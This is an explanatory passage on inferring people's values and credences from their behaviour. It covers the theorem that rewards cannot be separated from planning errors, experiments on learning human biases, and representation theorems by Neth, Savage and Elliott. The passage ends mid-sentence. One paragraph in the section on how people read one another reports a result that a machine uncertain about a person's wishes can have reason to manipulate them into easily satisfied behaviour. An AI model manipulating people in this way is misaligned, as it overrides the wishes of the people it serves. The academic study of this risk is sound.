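That dependence on language is also the basis for a standard objection to the argument. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct account of human values, and Occam's razor would then favor it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and admit that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language. But whoever designed such a language would already need to know the correct account, so the assumption would move from the prior into the definition of the language.

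Other measures of simplicity do little better. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it allows a new one in which the robot is indifferent in half of its situations and greedy in the rest.

### Where beliefs fit in

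The theorem splits a policy into rewards and a planner, with no separate term for beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs among the results of limited cognitive capacity, along with forgetfulness and limited planning, so an agent's false beliefs are part of its planner. In their terms, a robot that overestimates its risk of getting stranded has a slightly defective planner.

The argument extends easily to beliefs. Let G be a rule that takes a reward function R and believed transition probabilities T, and returns a policy. For any R and T, there is a G that ignores both and returns π, so behaviour alone doesn't limit beliefs either. But this works only because G can be any rule. The theorem doesn't show that beliefs and values are inseparable in an agent whose choices meet some standard of consistency, and it leaves open whether conditions like Ramsey's or Savage's would exclude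 the degenerate pairs.

One of the paper's appendices does give an example in which beliefs and values trade off directly. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a big pot and think, based on his manner, that he has them. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice is rational under both. A different belief about Bob's cards is enough to explain her call with the opposite values, without reversing the planner.

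Armstrong and Mindermann agree that watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would settle the question in practice, but they point out that anyone who interprets a human in this way is already assuming a great deal. They also consider examining the procedure Alice follows, which could show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if an internal quantity labelled "probability of winning" really is one.

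### Learning the mistakes from data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that cannot be inferred from behaviour. They think a few might be enough, with the rest learned from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions would be enough.

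Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around small grid maps in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a version that chose with softmax noise. A neural network learned the planner, on the assumption that an agent plans the same way on similar maps. That assumption isn't enough, because an agent that minimises −R plans consistently too. The researchers therefore added a second assumption, either by giving the system the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 maps or by starting the network as a copy of an optimal planner and letting it adjust from there.

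The table compares these methods with assuming a fixed planner throughout. The middle column gives the share of the available reward that someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, averaged over all the kinds of agent. The last column gives the share of an optimal agent's moves that each method predicted after the walls moved.

| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
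| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assume softmax choice | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner, with known rewards on most maps | 90% | 62% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86% | 64% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 3% | 72% |

The last row illustrates Christiano's point. The method with no normative assumption predicted the agent's actions best, but its inferences about the agent's goals were practically useless.

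Learning the planner also reduced the reward recovered. For an optimal agent, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward and the neural network about 87%, and Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Better methods have since reduced the loss. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using many examples with known rewards. The network came close to the maximum reward on Shah and colleagues' maps for every kind of agent. In a simulated robotics task, it inferred that an arm should pick up an object and place it at a goal after seeing only gestures towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards, while standard imitation methods made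 no progress.

Training on known rewards can work even when behaviour reverses the goal. Some of Schwarzer and colleagues' simulated arms reached for the mirror image of their target, and the system could still infer the target because it had learned from training examples how the two were related. But it had those examples only because the researchers had written the reward functions themselves. For a person, somebody has to judge what the person wanted in each training case, and the theorem shows that this judgement can't come from behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues accept the impossibility result and describe learning from estimated rewards as an open problem.

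The assumption is safer in the few activities whose goals are easy to state. Rawat and Rust mention tennis, where the server presumably wants to win the game. Fixing the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing lets an economist estimate the server's beliefs from the serves, provided that those beliefs take a fairly simple form.

### Assuming that agents are competent

If we assume that agents are usually fairly good at getting what they want, we can give incompetent planners a low prior probability. This removes the reversed pairs, in which an agent always does the worst thing by its own standards, but it makes the other two degenerate pairs more probable. The greedy robot values doing whatever it does, and the indifferent one values all outcomes equally, so neither can make a mistake by its own standards. A strong preference for competence therefore favours explanations in which the student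 who misses a deadline wanted to miss it.

An assumption that agents are competent has to be paired with some limit on what they can want. Shah and colleagues used such a limit, since their rewards could depend on the square an agent was in but not on the action it took. This leaves little room for a reward for following π. The limit is harmless on a grid, but a person may well care about how they do something as well as where they end up. It is also unclear whether an observer could measure competence independently. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to detect from behaviour whether a system is pursuing goals at all, and finds that one recent measure gives strange results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others.

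How much an observer can learn from an agent's choices depends on how competent it assumes the agent is. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an agent that starts out ignorant and improves with experience. They first assume only that its average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the agent did last, and over time the observer loses hardly more through these guesses than the agent loses through its own mistakes. But the observer cannot find out how much better that action is than the others. Whatever method it uses, there is some learner for which the observer's total error keeps growing in proportion to time.

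An observer can recover the sizes of the rewards under a stronger assumption, that the agent's choices settle into a softmax pattern with a known amount of randomness. In the simplest case, with only one situation, the observer fixes the sum of the rewards and then calculates each one from how often the agent takes each action. The observer sees only actions under either assumption, so the extra knowledge comes from assuming more about how the agent goes wrong.

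### How people read one another

People routinely infer each other's wishes and often agree about them, which can seem inexplicable if the theorem is right. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Psychologists have some idea of what these assumptions are. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger write in *Beyond rationality* that people interpret actions from infancy by assuming that others act efficiently. They suggest that adults adjust this assumption to the individual, so that a detour by someone who always dawdles is weaker evidence of what that person wants than the same detour by someone brisk.

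This answers the puzzle about people, but it still relies on assumptions, and the shared ones don't cover every case. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student misjudged the work, because they know how common that mistake is. A discussion under the blog post on preference uncertainty has a harder example. An observer might decide that someone who drinks coffee every morning doesn't really want it and is stuck with the habit. By similar reasoning, an observer might decide that people who have never tried heroin do want it, because they would act as if they wanted it after trying it, and that they are making a mistake by abstaining. Nearly everyone rejects the conclusion about heroin, but people's behaviour would be the same if it were true.

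Manipulation raises the same difficulty. Suppose a machine changes what a person does, through advertising or more harmful means, and the person then acts consistently in the new way. The person may still be rational and have new wishes, or may have kept the old wishes while the machine has overridden their ability to act on them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine uncertain between these explanations can have a reason to manipulate. It can induce behaviour whose supposed reward is very easy to maximise, and even a small probability that the person really has the new wishes may then make the manipulation look worthwhile.

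## The argument that weak rationality is enough to recover probabilities

Armstrong and Mindermann allow an agent's planner to be anything, while Ramsey's method works only for an agent that maximises expected utility. People fall somewhere in between. Neth argues that an observer can infer an agent's credences as long as the agent is consistent about very simple bets, however badly it handles more complicated choices. The argument uses a representation theorem that keeps Savage's way of comparing events but drops most of his rationality axioms.

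### Choices that Ramsey's method cannot handle

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make but no expected utility maximiser could make. The choices can be set out as four lotteries, each decided by drawing one ticket out of 100.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
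| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Someone might prefer A to B, because B carries a small risk of missing out on a certain million. The same person might prefer D to C, because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance and five million dollars is a lot more than one. No utility function allows both preferences. If nothing has a utility of 0, preferring D to C means that

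0.10·u($5m) > 0.11·u($1m).

Adding 0.89·u($1m) to both sides gives

0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m) > u($1m),

so B has a higher expected utility than A.

People also make choices that are harder to defend. The psychologists Michael Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete offered people a choice between two lotteries. The first had a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The second had a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96. Whatever amount someone hopes to win, the first lottery gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more. For example, the chance of winning at least $14 is 95% in the first and 90% in the second. Decision theorists say the first lottery *stochastically dominates* the second, and nearly all agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. Most people in the study chose the second lottery, perhaps because two of its three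 prizes were large.

Sometimes people can't rank their options. Someone deciding whether to become a doctor or a rock star may think neither career is better, without thinking they are exactly equal. A slightly higher salary for doctors would break an exact tie, but it might not help this person decide. Someone who cares only about money may also be unable to rank complicated investment portfolios, because comparing them takes too much work. Expected utility theory doesn't allow for this, since it gives every option a number.

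Neth's point is that people who make these choices seem to have credences, even if the choices are not rational. Someone who prefers A to B presumably does so because they have noticed the 1% chance of getting nothing. It would be odd to conclude that they have no credences, or that nobody could discover them.

Ramsey's assumption also makes decision theory useless as advice. An adviser has to know people's credences to tell them to maximise expected utility, but Ramsey's method finds credences only for people who already maximise it. The method also requires an agent that draws very fine distinctions between prizes. An agent that recognised only two outcomes, good and bad, could still think rain more likely than snow, but Ramsey's method could not measure its credence in either.

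### Ranking events with two prizes

Neth's starting point is Savage's test act. Write bXw for the test act that gives the better prize b if event X happens and the worse prize w if it does not. The symbol ≻ means that the agent strictly prefers one option to another, and ≿ that it likes the first at least as much. Comparative probability then has a short definition: the agent treats X as at least as likely as Y, written X ≽ Y, if

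bXw ≿ bYw for some prizes b and w with b ≻ w.

Because both bets offer the same two prizes, the definition can ignore most of what makes people's choices irregular. A cautious person and a reckless one may disagree about how much a bet on rain is worth, but each should still want the better prize to depend on the event they think is more likely. Nobody has to weigh a small chance of a large prize against a large chance of a small one, the tradeoff that produces the Allais preferences.

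### The six axioms

The ranking is useful only if it behaves like a ranking of probabilities, and Neth sets six conditions on preferences to ensure this. Two, Non-Degeneracy and Event Richness, are structure axioms. The other four restrict how the agent chooses.

*Outcome Independence* requires the ranking to be the same for every pair of prizes. If bXw ≿ bYw for some b ≻ w, then b′Xw′ ≿ b′Yw′ for every other pair b′ ≻ w′. Someone who would rather bet on X when the prize is one dollar, but on Y when it is two dollars, breaks this axiom. So does someone who would rather bet on heads than on rain when the prize is £10, but on rain when the prize is an umbrella. The umbrella is worth more to them in wet weather, so their choice depends on more than how likely rain is.

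*Non-Degeneracy* requires only that the agent prefer some prize b to some other prize w (b ≻ w). The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who violates it by being indifferent between all outcomes. The monk may have definite credences, but no bet could reveal them. Neth therefore treats the axiom as a condition for measuring credences rather than for having them.

*Restricted Ordering* concerns bets that share the same two prizes. It requires that, for all events X, Y and Z and any b ≻ w, either bXw ≿ bYw or bYw ≿ bXw, and if bXw ≿ bYw and bYw ≿ bZw, then bXw ≿ bZw. The would-be doctor or rock star can satisfy the axiom, because it does not require ranking the prizes of one bet against those of another. But someone with no view about whether life on Mars is more likely than rain tomorrow violates it. Mackenzie (2019), in *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with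 or without atoms*, cites an experiment that found people unable to rank options and distinguished this from indifference. Many philosophers think such a person has imprecise credences, which no single number describes. Neth sets these agents aside because the aim is to explain how someone with some irrational preferences can still have precise credences.

*Certain Prize* requires that

b ≿ bXw ≿ w

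for every event X and any b ≻ w. Getting the better prize for certain must be at least as good as betting on it, and the bet must be at least as good as getting the worse prize for certain. A gambler who enjoys the suspense might break this by preferring a coin toss for $100 to simply receiving $100. An observer could try to rescue the axiom by counting "$100 won in suspense" as a different prize, but the same trick would make almost any behaviour consistent. Neth rejects it and accepts that the method doesn't work for people who love gambling.

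*Alternative Prize* considers what happens when both bets get an extra way to win. If Z is an event that cannot happen together with X or with Y, then

bXw ≻ bYw if and only if b(X∪Z)w ≻ b(Y∪Z)w,

where X∪Z means that X or Z happens. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on snow should also rather bet on "rain or fog without rain or snow" than on "snow or fog without rain or snow".

Daniel Ellsberg published the well-known exception in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". They prefer the bets whose chances they know, which are 1/3 and 2/3. But the first preference implies that red is likelier than black, and the second implies the reverse, since both of its bets include yellow. *Alternative Prize* rules out this pair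 of preferences, and no probability function could produce them through test acts. Neth therefore excludes these agents too, which gives up more than excluding gamblers does, because many theorists think Ellsberg's choices are reasonable. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), for example, attributes them to a "sensible" decision maker.

The last axiom, *Event Richness*, requires the agent to be able to divide events very finely. If bXw ≻ bYw, there must be a way of dividing all the states into finitely many events C₁, …, Cₙ, such that

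bXw ≻ b(Y∪Cᵢ)w

for each of them. In other words, if X is likelier than Y, the agent can cut the world into pieces so small that adding any one of them to Y still leaves X likelier. Savage's repeated coin tosses would provide the pieces, and the coin need not be fair. An agent that considered nothing except one roll of a fair die would break the axiom. It thinks "one or two" likelier than "three", but the smallest event it can add to "three" is another single face, and adding "one" makes the two bets equal. There is nothing irrational about this agent. It just has too few events for the observer to work with.

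### From a ranking to a number

Neth's Theorem 1 concerns the first five axioms. Preferences satisfy them if and only if the ranking ≽ is a *qualitative probability*, which means that it meets four conditions:

- it is complete and transitive;
- every event is at least as likely as an impossible one and at most as likely as a certain one;
- a certain event is strictly likelier than an impossible one;
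- adding the same separate event to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.

Most of the proof just translates preferences into likelihoods. For instance, the bet on an event that is certain is the same as getting b outright, so *Certain Prize* becomes the second condition. *Alternative Prize* becomes the fourth.

The "if" half, which runs from the ranking back to the axioms, is not quite right as Neth states it, because the definition of ≽ requires the agent to favour X over Y for only some pair of prizes. An agent could rank bets for money perfectly and prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, but have no preferences among uncertain bets for the two holidays. Its money bets would give it a faultless ranking of events, yet it would break *Outcome Independence*. Both halves hold if the observer uses a single pair of prizes throughout.

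A qualitative probability may still be impossible to express in numbers. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved this in 1959 with an example that needs only five states. Call the states 1 to 5, and suppose that an agent makes these four comparisons:

| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 3 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 or 4 |
| 1 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| 1, 3 or 4 | 2 or 5 |

A ranking of all 32 events can include these comparisons and satisfy all four conditions, but no probability function can match it. If one did, the probabilities in the left column would add up to less than those in the right. But each column contains states 1, 3 and 4 twice and states 2 and 5 once, so the totals have to be equal.

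*Event Richness* removes such cases. Theorem 2 states that if preferences satisfy all six axioms, there is exactly one finitely additive probability function P such that

P(X) ≥ P(Y) if and only if X ≽ Y.

"Finitely additive" means that, for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities.

From this point on, the proof is Savage's, and it also gives a way to measure P. The axioms guarantee that for any whole number n, the observer can divide the states into n events, called cells, that the agent treats as equally likely. For an event X, let k be the largest number of cells such that X is at least as likely as k of them together. The fraction k/n is an estimate of P(X) that approaches the exact value as n grows. Neth compares this to finding the area of a shape by drawing it on squared paper and counting squares, then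 repeating with smaller squares.

Only one probability function can match the ranking. Any function that matches it must give each of the n equal cells a probability of 1/n, so P(X) must lie between k/n and (k + 1)/n. Two matching functions can therefore differ by at most 1/n. Since this is true however large n is, the two functions must be the same.

Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.37. With 10 equal cells, it would rather bet on rain than on any three cells, but would rather bet on any four cells than on rain, so the estimate is 0.3. With 100 cells, it is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on 37 cells, so the estimate is 0.37.

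The observer can find the right number of cells by roughly halving the range of possibilities with each question, instead of trying every number in turn. With 100 cells, suppose the agent prefers a bet on 50 cells to a bet on rain, prefers rain to 25, and is indifferent between rain and 37. It then prefers 43, 40, and 38 cells to rain. These six answers leave 37 as the only possibility. No event would need more than seven, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 cases.

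Finding the cells takes more work, because checking that 100 cells are equally likely means establishing 99 indifferences. The rest follow by transitivity. With only two prizes, the observer can't test for indifference by adding a penny to one of the bets, but can add a very unlikely event to one bet, then to the other, and check that the agent chooses the bet with the addition each time.

### An agent that distorts probabilities

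The advantage over Ramsey is clearest with an agent that has ordinary credences but gives them the wrong weight. Suppose that it values a bet at

u(w) + φ(P(X))·(u(b) − u(w)),

where the weighting function is φ(P) = P². An expected utility maximiser would have φ(P) = P. Squaring makes every chance short of certainty count for less than it should, so this agent is very cautious. For a lottery with several prizes, it applies φ to the chance of doing at least as well as each prize. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, it values Allais's lotteries A and B at 1 and 0.9901, and C and D at 0.0121 and 0.02. It therefore prefers A to B and D to C.

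If the agent's credence in rain is 0.3, with u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0, it values a bet on rain at 0.3² = 0.09, so it is indifferent between the bet and a certain prize with a utility of 0.09. Ramsey's ratio of utility gaps then gives a credence of 0.09 in rain. For a bet on dry weather, the ratio gives 0.7² = 0.49. The two credences add up to only 0.58, although one of the events is bound to happen.

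This calculation assumes that the observer knows the agent's true utilities. Ramsey's observer has to find them with coin tosses, and the agent distorts those as well. It values a coin toss between b and w at 0.25, so the observer would assign a utility of 0.5 to a prize whose true utility is 0.25. If the observer keeps halving the gaps in this way and then applies the ratio, they get credences of about 0.36 in rain and 0.84 in dry weather, which add up to 1.20. An observer who cross-checked the scale with other coin tosses would find contradictions, but would still not know the agent's credences.

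With test acts and ten equal cells, the agent values a bet on three cells at 0.09 and a bet on four at 0.16. It values a bet on rain at 0.09, the same as the bet on three cells, so the observer correctly concludes that its credence in rain is 0.3. The distortion doesn't affect this conclusion because squaring two positive numbers never changes which is larger. Any other weighting function that always increases with P would give the same result, even one that varied with the size of the prizes.

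The weight an agent gives to a chance must still increase whenever the chance does. An agent that treated every chance below 1% as zero would violate *Alternative Prize*. It would be indifferent between a bet with a 0.5% chance of winning and a bet that could not win. But if a separate event with a chance of 0.8% were added to both bets, their chances would be 1.3% and 0.8%, and the agent would prefer the first. People who ignore small risks may well behave like this, so an observer would have to be careful when measuring their credences in unlikely events.

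### How much weaker the assumptions are

Savage derived the ranking of events from the *Sure-Thing Principle*, an axiom that requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any states in which they give the same outcome. In the table of lotteries, A gives the same prize as B on tickets 12 to 100, and C gives the same prize as D. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Savage's agent must therefore prefer C to D if it prefers A to B, so it cannot have Allais preferences.

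*Alternative Prize* is the same principle restricted to test acts. Suppose two bets on X and Y both give w if Z happens. The axiom concerns whether the agent's preference between them changes when both give b there instead. Allais's choices involve three prizes, so the restricted version doesn't apply to them. Savage also requires the agent to rank all acts completely and transitively, including acts that nobody could ever offer. Neth requires this only for test acts with the same prizes. The structure axioms are the same as Savage's, so the new theorem covers every agent that Savage's theorem covers and many others.

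Much of this was already in *Foundations of Measurement*, a 1971 textbook by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky. Three of their axioms are equivalent to *Outcome Independence*, *Certain Prize* and *Alternative Prize*, but they also assumed complete and transitive preferences over all acts. Neth drops that assumption and adds the converse half of Theorem 1. This is a modest mathematical step, valuable mainly because it shows how little of an agent's behaviour must be orderly for an observer to measure its credences.

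Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, had also derived probabilities without assuming expected utility. Their agent can have Allais preferences, but it must rank all acts and never choose a stochastically dominated one. Most people in Birnbaum and Navarrete's study would fail the second requirement.

From these demands, Machina and Schmeidler derive a probability function that is relevant to every choice the agent makes. Their agent is indifferent between any two acts that give the same prizes with the same probabilities, however complicated the acts are. Neth's P is guaranteed to match only the choices between test acts. An agent could satisfy all six axioms and still choose among three-prize lotteries by the alphabetical order of their names, in which case knowing P would not help predict those choices.

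Neth sees this gap between credences and complicated choices as an advantage, because it allows for useful advice. Suppose Ann would rather win a dollar if a red marble is drawn from an urn than if a black one is. She is offered two bets that both pay two dollars if the marble is yellow. The first also pays a dollar on red, and the second a dollar on black. Since Ann thinks red is more likely than black, the first bet stochastically dominates the second, and an adviser can tell her to take it. She might not have noticed this, and might even have preferred the second bet. An adviser using Savage's theorem could not help her this way, because its axioms apply only to people who would already have chosen correctly.

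### Whether an agent needs infinitely many events

No finite set of states can satisfy *Event Richness*. In a finite set, some event would be the least likely of those the agent thought possible, and the axiom would require the observer to divide the states into pieces even less likely than that one, which is impossible. Neth admits this is awkward, since an agent with finitely many states could surely have credences, and mentions that other axioms would work for finite sets but are complicated and less intuitive.

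The infinity requirement matters only if the observer wants an exact probability for every event. Finitely many cells are enough for a good approximation. If an agent with a probabilistic ranking treats 100 cells as equally likely, and ranks rain as more likely than 37 of them combined but less likely than 38, its credence in rain must be between 0.37 and 0.38.

Not every event has to be divisible, either. An *atom* is an event the agent thinks possible but cannot split into less likely parts it also thinks possible. For example, someone might give a 40% chance to a power cut that would stop every roulette wheel and after which they would learn nothing more about the world. *Event Richness* rules out atoms. Mackenzie proves that the ranking can still have exactly one matching probability function if some event without atoms is at least as likely as its complement. In the example, the event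 of no power cut has a 60% chance, so it would meet this condition if the wheels could divide it indefinitely. Another of Mackenzie's conditions allows every event to be built from atoms, provided that each atom has enough less likely events to outweigh it three times over, but this still requires infinitely many events.

Mackenzie's results need one further axiom, which Neth adds in a separate theorem. Finite additivity allows a lottery with infinitely many tickets in which every ticket has a probability of zero, even though one is certain to win. To exclude this, Neth requires that if a bet on Y is at least as good as a bet on each of a series of ever larger events X₁, X₂, …, it is also at least as good as a bet on at least one of them happening. The mathematician Carlos Villegas showed in 1964 that the corresponding condition on likelihoods makes probabilities add up over infinite series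 of mutually exclusive events too. Statisticians rely on this property in many proofs that people with different starting credences will come to agree as they see more evidence.

The rationality axioms are harder to relax. By Theorem 1, if an agent breaks *Certain Prize* or *Alternative Prize* with the chosen prizes, no probability function can match its ranking of events. Measuring such an agent's beliefs would require a different method, and Elliott has proved a theorem for agents whose credences need not obey the laws of probability.

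### Whether the ranking is more basic than the numbers

People find it easier to judge which of two events is more likely than to put a number on either. Neth suggests that this may be because people's beliefs are comparisons. On this view, called *comparativism*, Ann believes that rain is more likely than snow, but "0.37" is only a convenient way to describe rain's place in her ranking. This would explain why *Event Richness* seems implausible as a condition for having beliefs. An agent with few events would still have all its comparative beliefs, and would lack only the extra comparisons needed for exactly one set of numbers to fit them.

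Neth connects the idea with the eighteenth-century definition of probability associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, which divides the number of equally possible cases in which an event happens by the total number of cases. Critics have long objected that "equally possible" can only mean "equally probable", which makes the definition circular. In Neth's version, the equal cases are those the agent treats alike when betting, so the observer can identify them before assigning a number to anything.

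Comparativists have to explain what it means to be twice as confident in one thing as in another. One answer uses equal parts, as with lengths. Ann is twice as confident of rain as of snow if she could split rain into two events, each exactly as likely to her as snow. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Ratio Challenge for Comparativism*, argues that at least some comparativists can make sense of such claims. Elliott, in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Belief*, doubts that a ranking can capture every meaningful difference between people's beliefs, or deal with common kinds of irrationality.

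Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, gives an example in which the ranking is too coarse to determine exact probabilities. It can be restated as a race between three horses. Ann thinks that the first horse is exactly as likely to win as the other two together, and that the second is more likely to win than the third. Her credences could be 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, or 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Both produce the same ranking of every event in the race, so no test act on the race alone can distinguish them.

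Other bets can distinguish the two sets of credences. Ann might have to choose between a prize with a utility of 1 if the second horse wins and a prize with a utility of 2 if the third horse wins, with zero utility otherwise. If she maximises expected utility, the first set of credences makes her indifferent, since both bets are worth 2/6. With the second set, the bets are worth 3/8 and 2/8, so she prefers the one on the second horse. Elliott concludes that the ratios between her credences have a meaning that her ranking doesn't capture, and that this meaning comes at least partly from how credences and utilities combine in her choices. Adding judgements about how likely one event is given another does not fully solve the problem, because those judgements distinguish these two sets of credences but not the second set from 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10.

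A comparativist can reply that Ann would also compare the horses with coin tosses. If she treats 100 sequences of tosses as equally likely, the second horse's winning is as likely as getting one of 33 of them on the first set of credences, and one of 37 on the second. Elliott answers that someone would have to show that Ann's ranking extends to all these extra events, and that there is little reason to think it does when her choices between ordinary bets already explain the ratios.

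An observer can use Neth's approach to measure Ann's credences only if she has opinions about a great many coin tosses. Elliott's approach can use the three horses alone, but it requires prizes with known differences in utility and an agent that maximises expected utility. It would therefore give the wrong credences for the agent that squares its probabilities.

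## A theorem for agents whose beliefs break the laws of probability

Someone who has no time to do the arithmetic might give a credence of 0.4 to 1,001 being a prime number. It equals 7 × 11 × 13, so it is not prime in any possible state. Neth and Savage treat events as sets of states, which makes "1,001 is prime" the empty set, and every probability function gives the empty set a probability of zero. Their theorems therefore cannot represent this person's credence, although most people are unsure about many such claims. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, gives a way to measure these credences.

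Elliott's agents may miss logical implications, and may be more confident of a specific claim than of a general one that it implies. They may have opinions about only a few propositions and choose badly among complicated options. But they must maximise expected utility when choosing among a limited class of simple gambles.

### Gambles that carry their own conditions

Let bXw again stand for a gamble that gives b if X is true and w if it is not. X, b and w are all propositions, and Elliott allows two propositions to differ even if they are logically equivalent. The agent must believe that b implies X and that w implies not-X. For a gamble on rain, b could be "£100 on a wet day" and w "nothing on a dry day". The gamble never gives £100 on a dry day, so it doesn't matter whether the money would be worth the same in dry weather. This removes the need for state-independent utility and ethically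 neutral propositions.

However, the observer must know some of the agent's beliefs in advance, namely which propositions it thinks imply which others. Elliott suggests making a guess and testing it. An agent that believes X implies Y should value X and "X and Y" equally, so if it doesn't, the guess was probably wrong. Several guesses may pass this test, and Elliott would then favour the ones that make the agent's beliefs mostly accurate. The observer must also know which propositions the agent has credences about, because the theorem is only a way to work out how strong those credences are.

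### Utilities from coin tosses

Elliott, like Ramsey, starts with a proposition that has a credence of 1/2. The observer can't swap the prizes of a coin bet directly, because "£100 and heads" can't happen if the coin lands tails. But "£100 and tails" is just as good to anyone who doesn't care about the coin, so the observer can use that instead. One axiom requires such substitutes to exist for every pair of outcomes.

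Let H be the half-credence proposition, and take any four outcomes o₁, o₂, o₃ and o₄. An agent that maximises expected utility likes o₁Ho₄ at least as much as o₂Ho₃ exactly when

½u(o₁) + ½u(o₄) ≥ ½u(o₂) + ½u(o₃),

which is the same as

u(o₁) − u(o₂) ≥ u(o₃) − u(o₄).

The choice between two coin tosses therefore shows which of two gaps in utility is larger. If the agent's comparisons of gaps are orderly enough, a theorem in *Foundations of Measurement* turns them into a utility function. Elliott's main axioms for this stage are:

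- The agent can rank all the outcomes and gambles, and the ranking is transitive.
- Half-credence gambles with equally good outcomes are equally good, whichever proposition decides them.
- Comparisons of gaps are transitive.
- There are enough outcomes to match one gap with another, and no outcome is infinitely better than another.
- No gamble is better than its better outcome or worse than its worse one.
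- Every gamble is exactly as good as some outcome or some half-credence gamble.

The cautious agent that squares its probabilities breaks the third of these. It values a coin toss at a quarter of the better outcome's utility plus three quarters of the worse one's. A toss between utilities of 4 and 0 is then worth 1, the same as a toss that gives 1 either way, so the observer concludes that the gap from 1 to 4 equals the gap from 0 to 1. A toss between 1 and 5 and a toss between 0 and 8 are both worth 2, so the gap from 0 to 1 seems to equal the gap from 5 to 8. The gaps from 1 to 4 and from 5 to 8 should then be equal too, which would make a toss between 4 and 5 worth the same as a toss between 1 and 8. But the agent values the first at 4.25 and the second at 2.75. Elliott's theorem therefore doesn't apply to this agent, but Neth's recovers its credences correctly.

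### Credences from utilities

With the utilities in place, Elliott defines the credence in X by Ramsey's ratio:

Cr(X) = (u(bXw) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w)).

Cr is a credence function, which need not be a probability function. The definition works only if every gamble on X gives the same fraction, whatever the prizes. Another axiom requires this, and Elliott thinks it is the least plausible of the axioms. A final axiom requires the agent to treat propositions alike if it believes they are equivalent.

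If an agent's preferences meet all the conditions, there are functions u and Cr such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher u, and the utility of every gamble in the class is

u(bXw) = Cr(X)·u(b) + Cr(not-X)·u(w).

Only one Cr does this, and only one u does, up to the choice of zero and unit. Cr's uniqueness is stronger in one respect than that of Savage's probabilities. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that Savage's function is unique only among probability functions. Elliott's Cr is unique among all functions, including those that break the laws of probability, provided that the agent combines credences and utilities by the expected utility rule.

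### How incoherent the credences can be

Elliott gives a small example with six propositions: heads, X, "X or Y", and the negation of each. Outcomes have a utility of 1, 0.5 or 0. The agent assigns a value of 0.75 to a gamble that yields the best outcome if X is true and the worst if it is false, but only 0.25 to the same gamble on "X or Y". Its credence in X is therefore three times its credence in "X or Y", even though X implies "X or Y". Elliott's axioms allow this because they connect each proposition only to its negation and to any others that the agent thinks equivalent. Neth's axioms rule the agent out because it would rather bet on X than on the larger event "X or Y".

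The example also shows how few events the theorem needs. Elliott's agent has opinions about one coin and two other matters, whereas Neth requires infinitely many states. However, with only three levels of outcome, the outcomes and coin tosses have utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the last axiom in the list allows no other credences. If the agent's credence in X were 0.6, the gamble on X would fall between 0.5 and 0.75, and no outcome or coin toss would match it. Elliott shows that the observer can drop the axiom and conclude only that the credence lies in that range. The observer still couldn't tell whether the agent's opinion was vague or there were too few outcomes to measure it.

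Credences in an event and its complement always add up to 1 in this theorem, because "£100 if it rains, otherwise nothing" and "nothing if it stays dry, otherwise £100" count as the same gamble. The earlier theorem in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* allows an agent to value them differently. Suppose that £100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, and that the agent values the first wording at 0.7 and the second at 0.6. The first gives a credence in rain of

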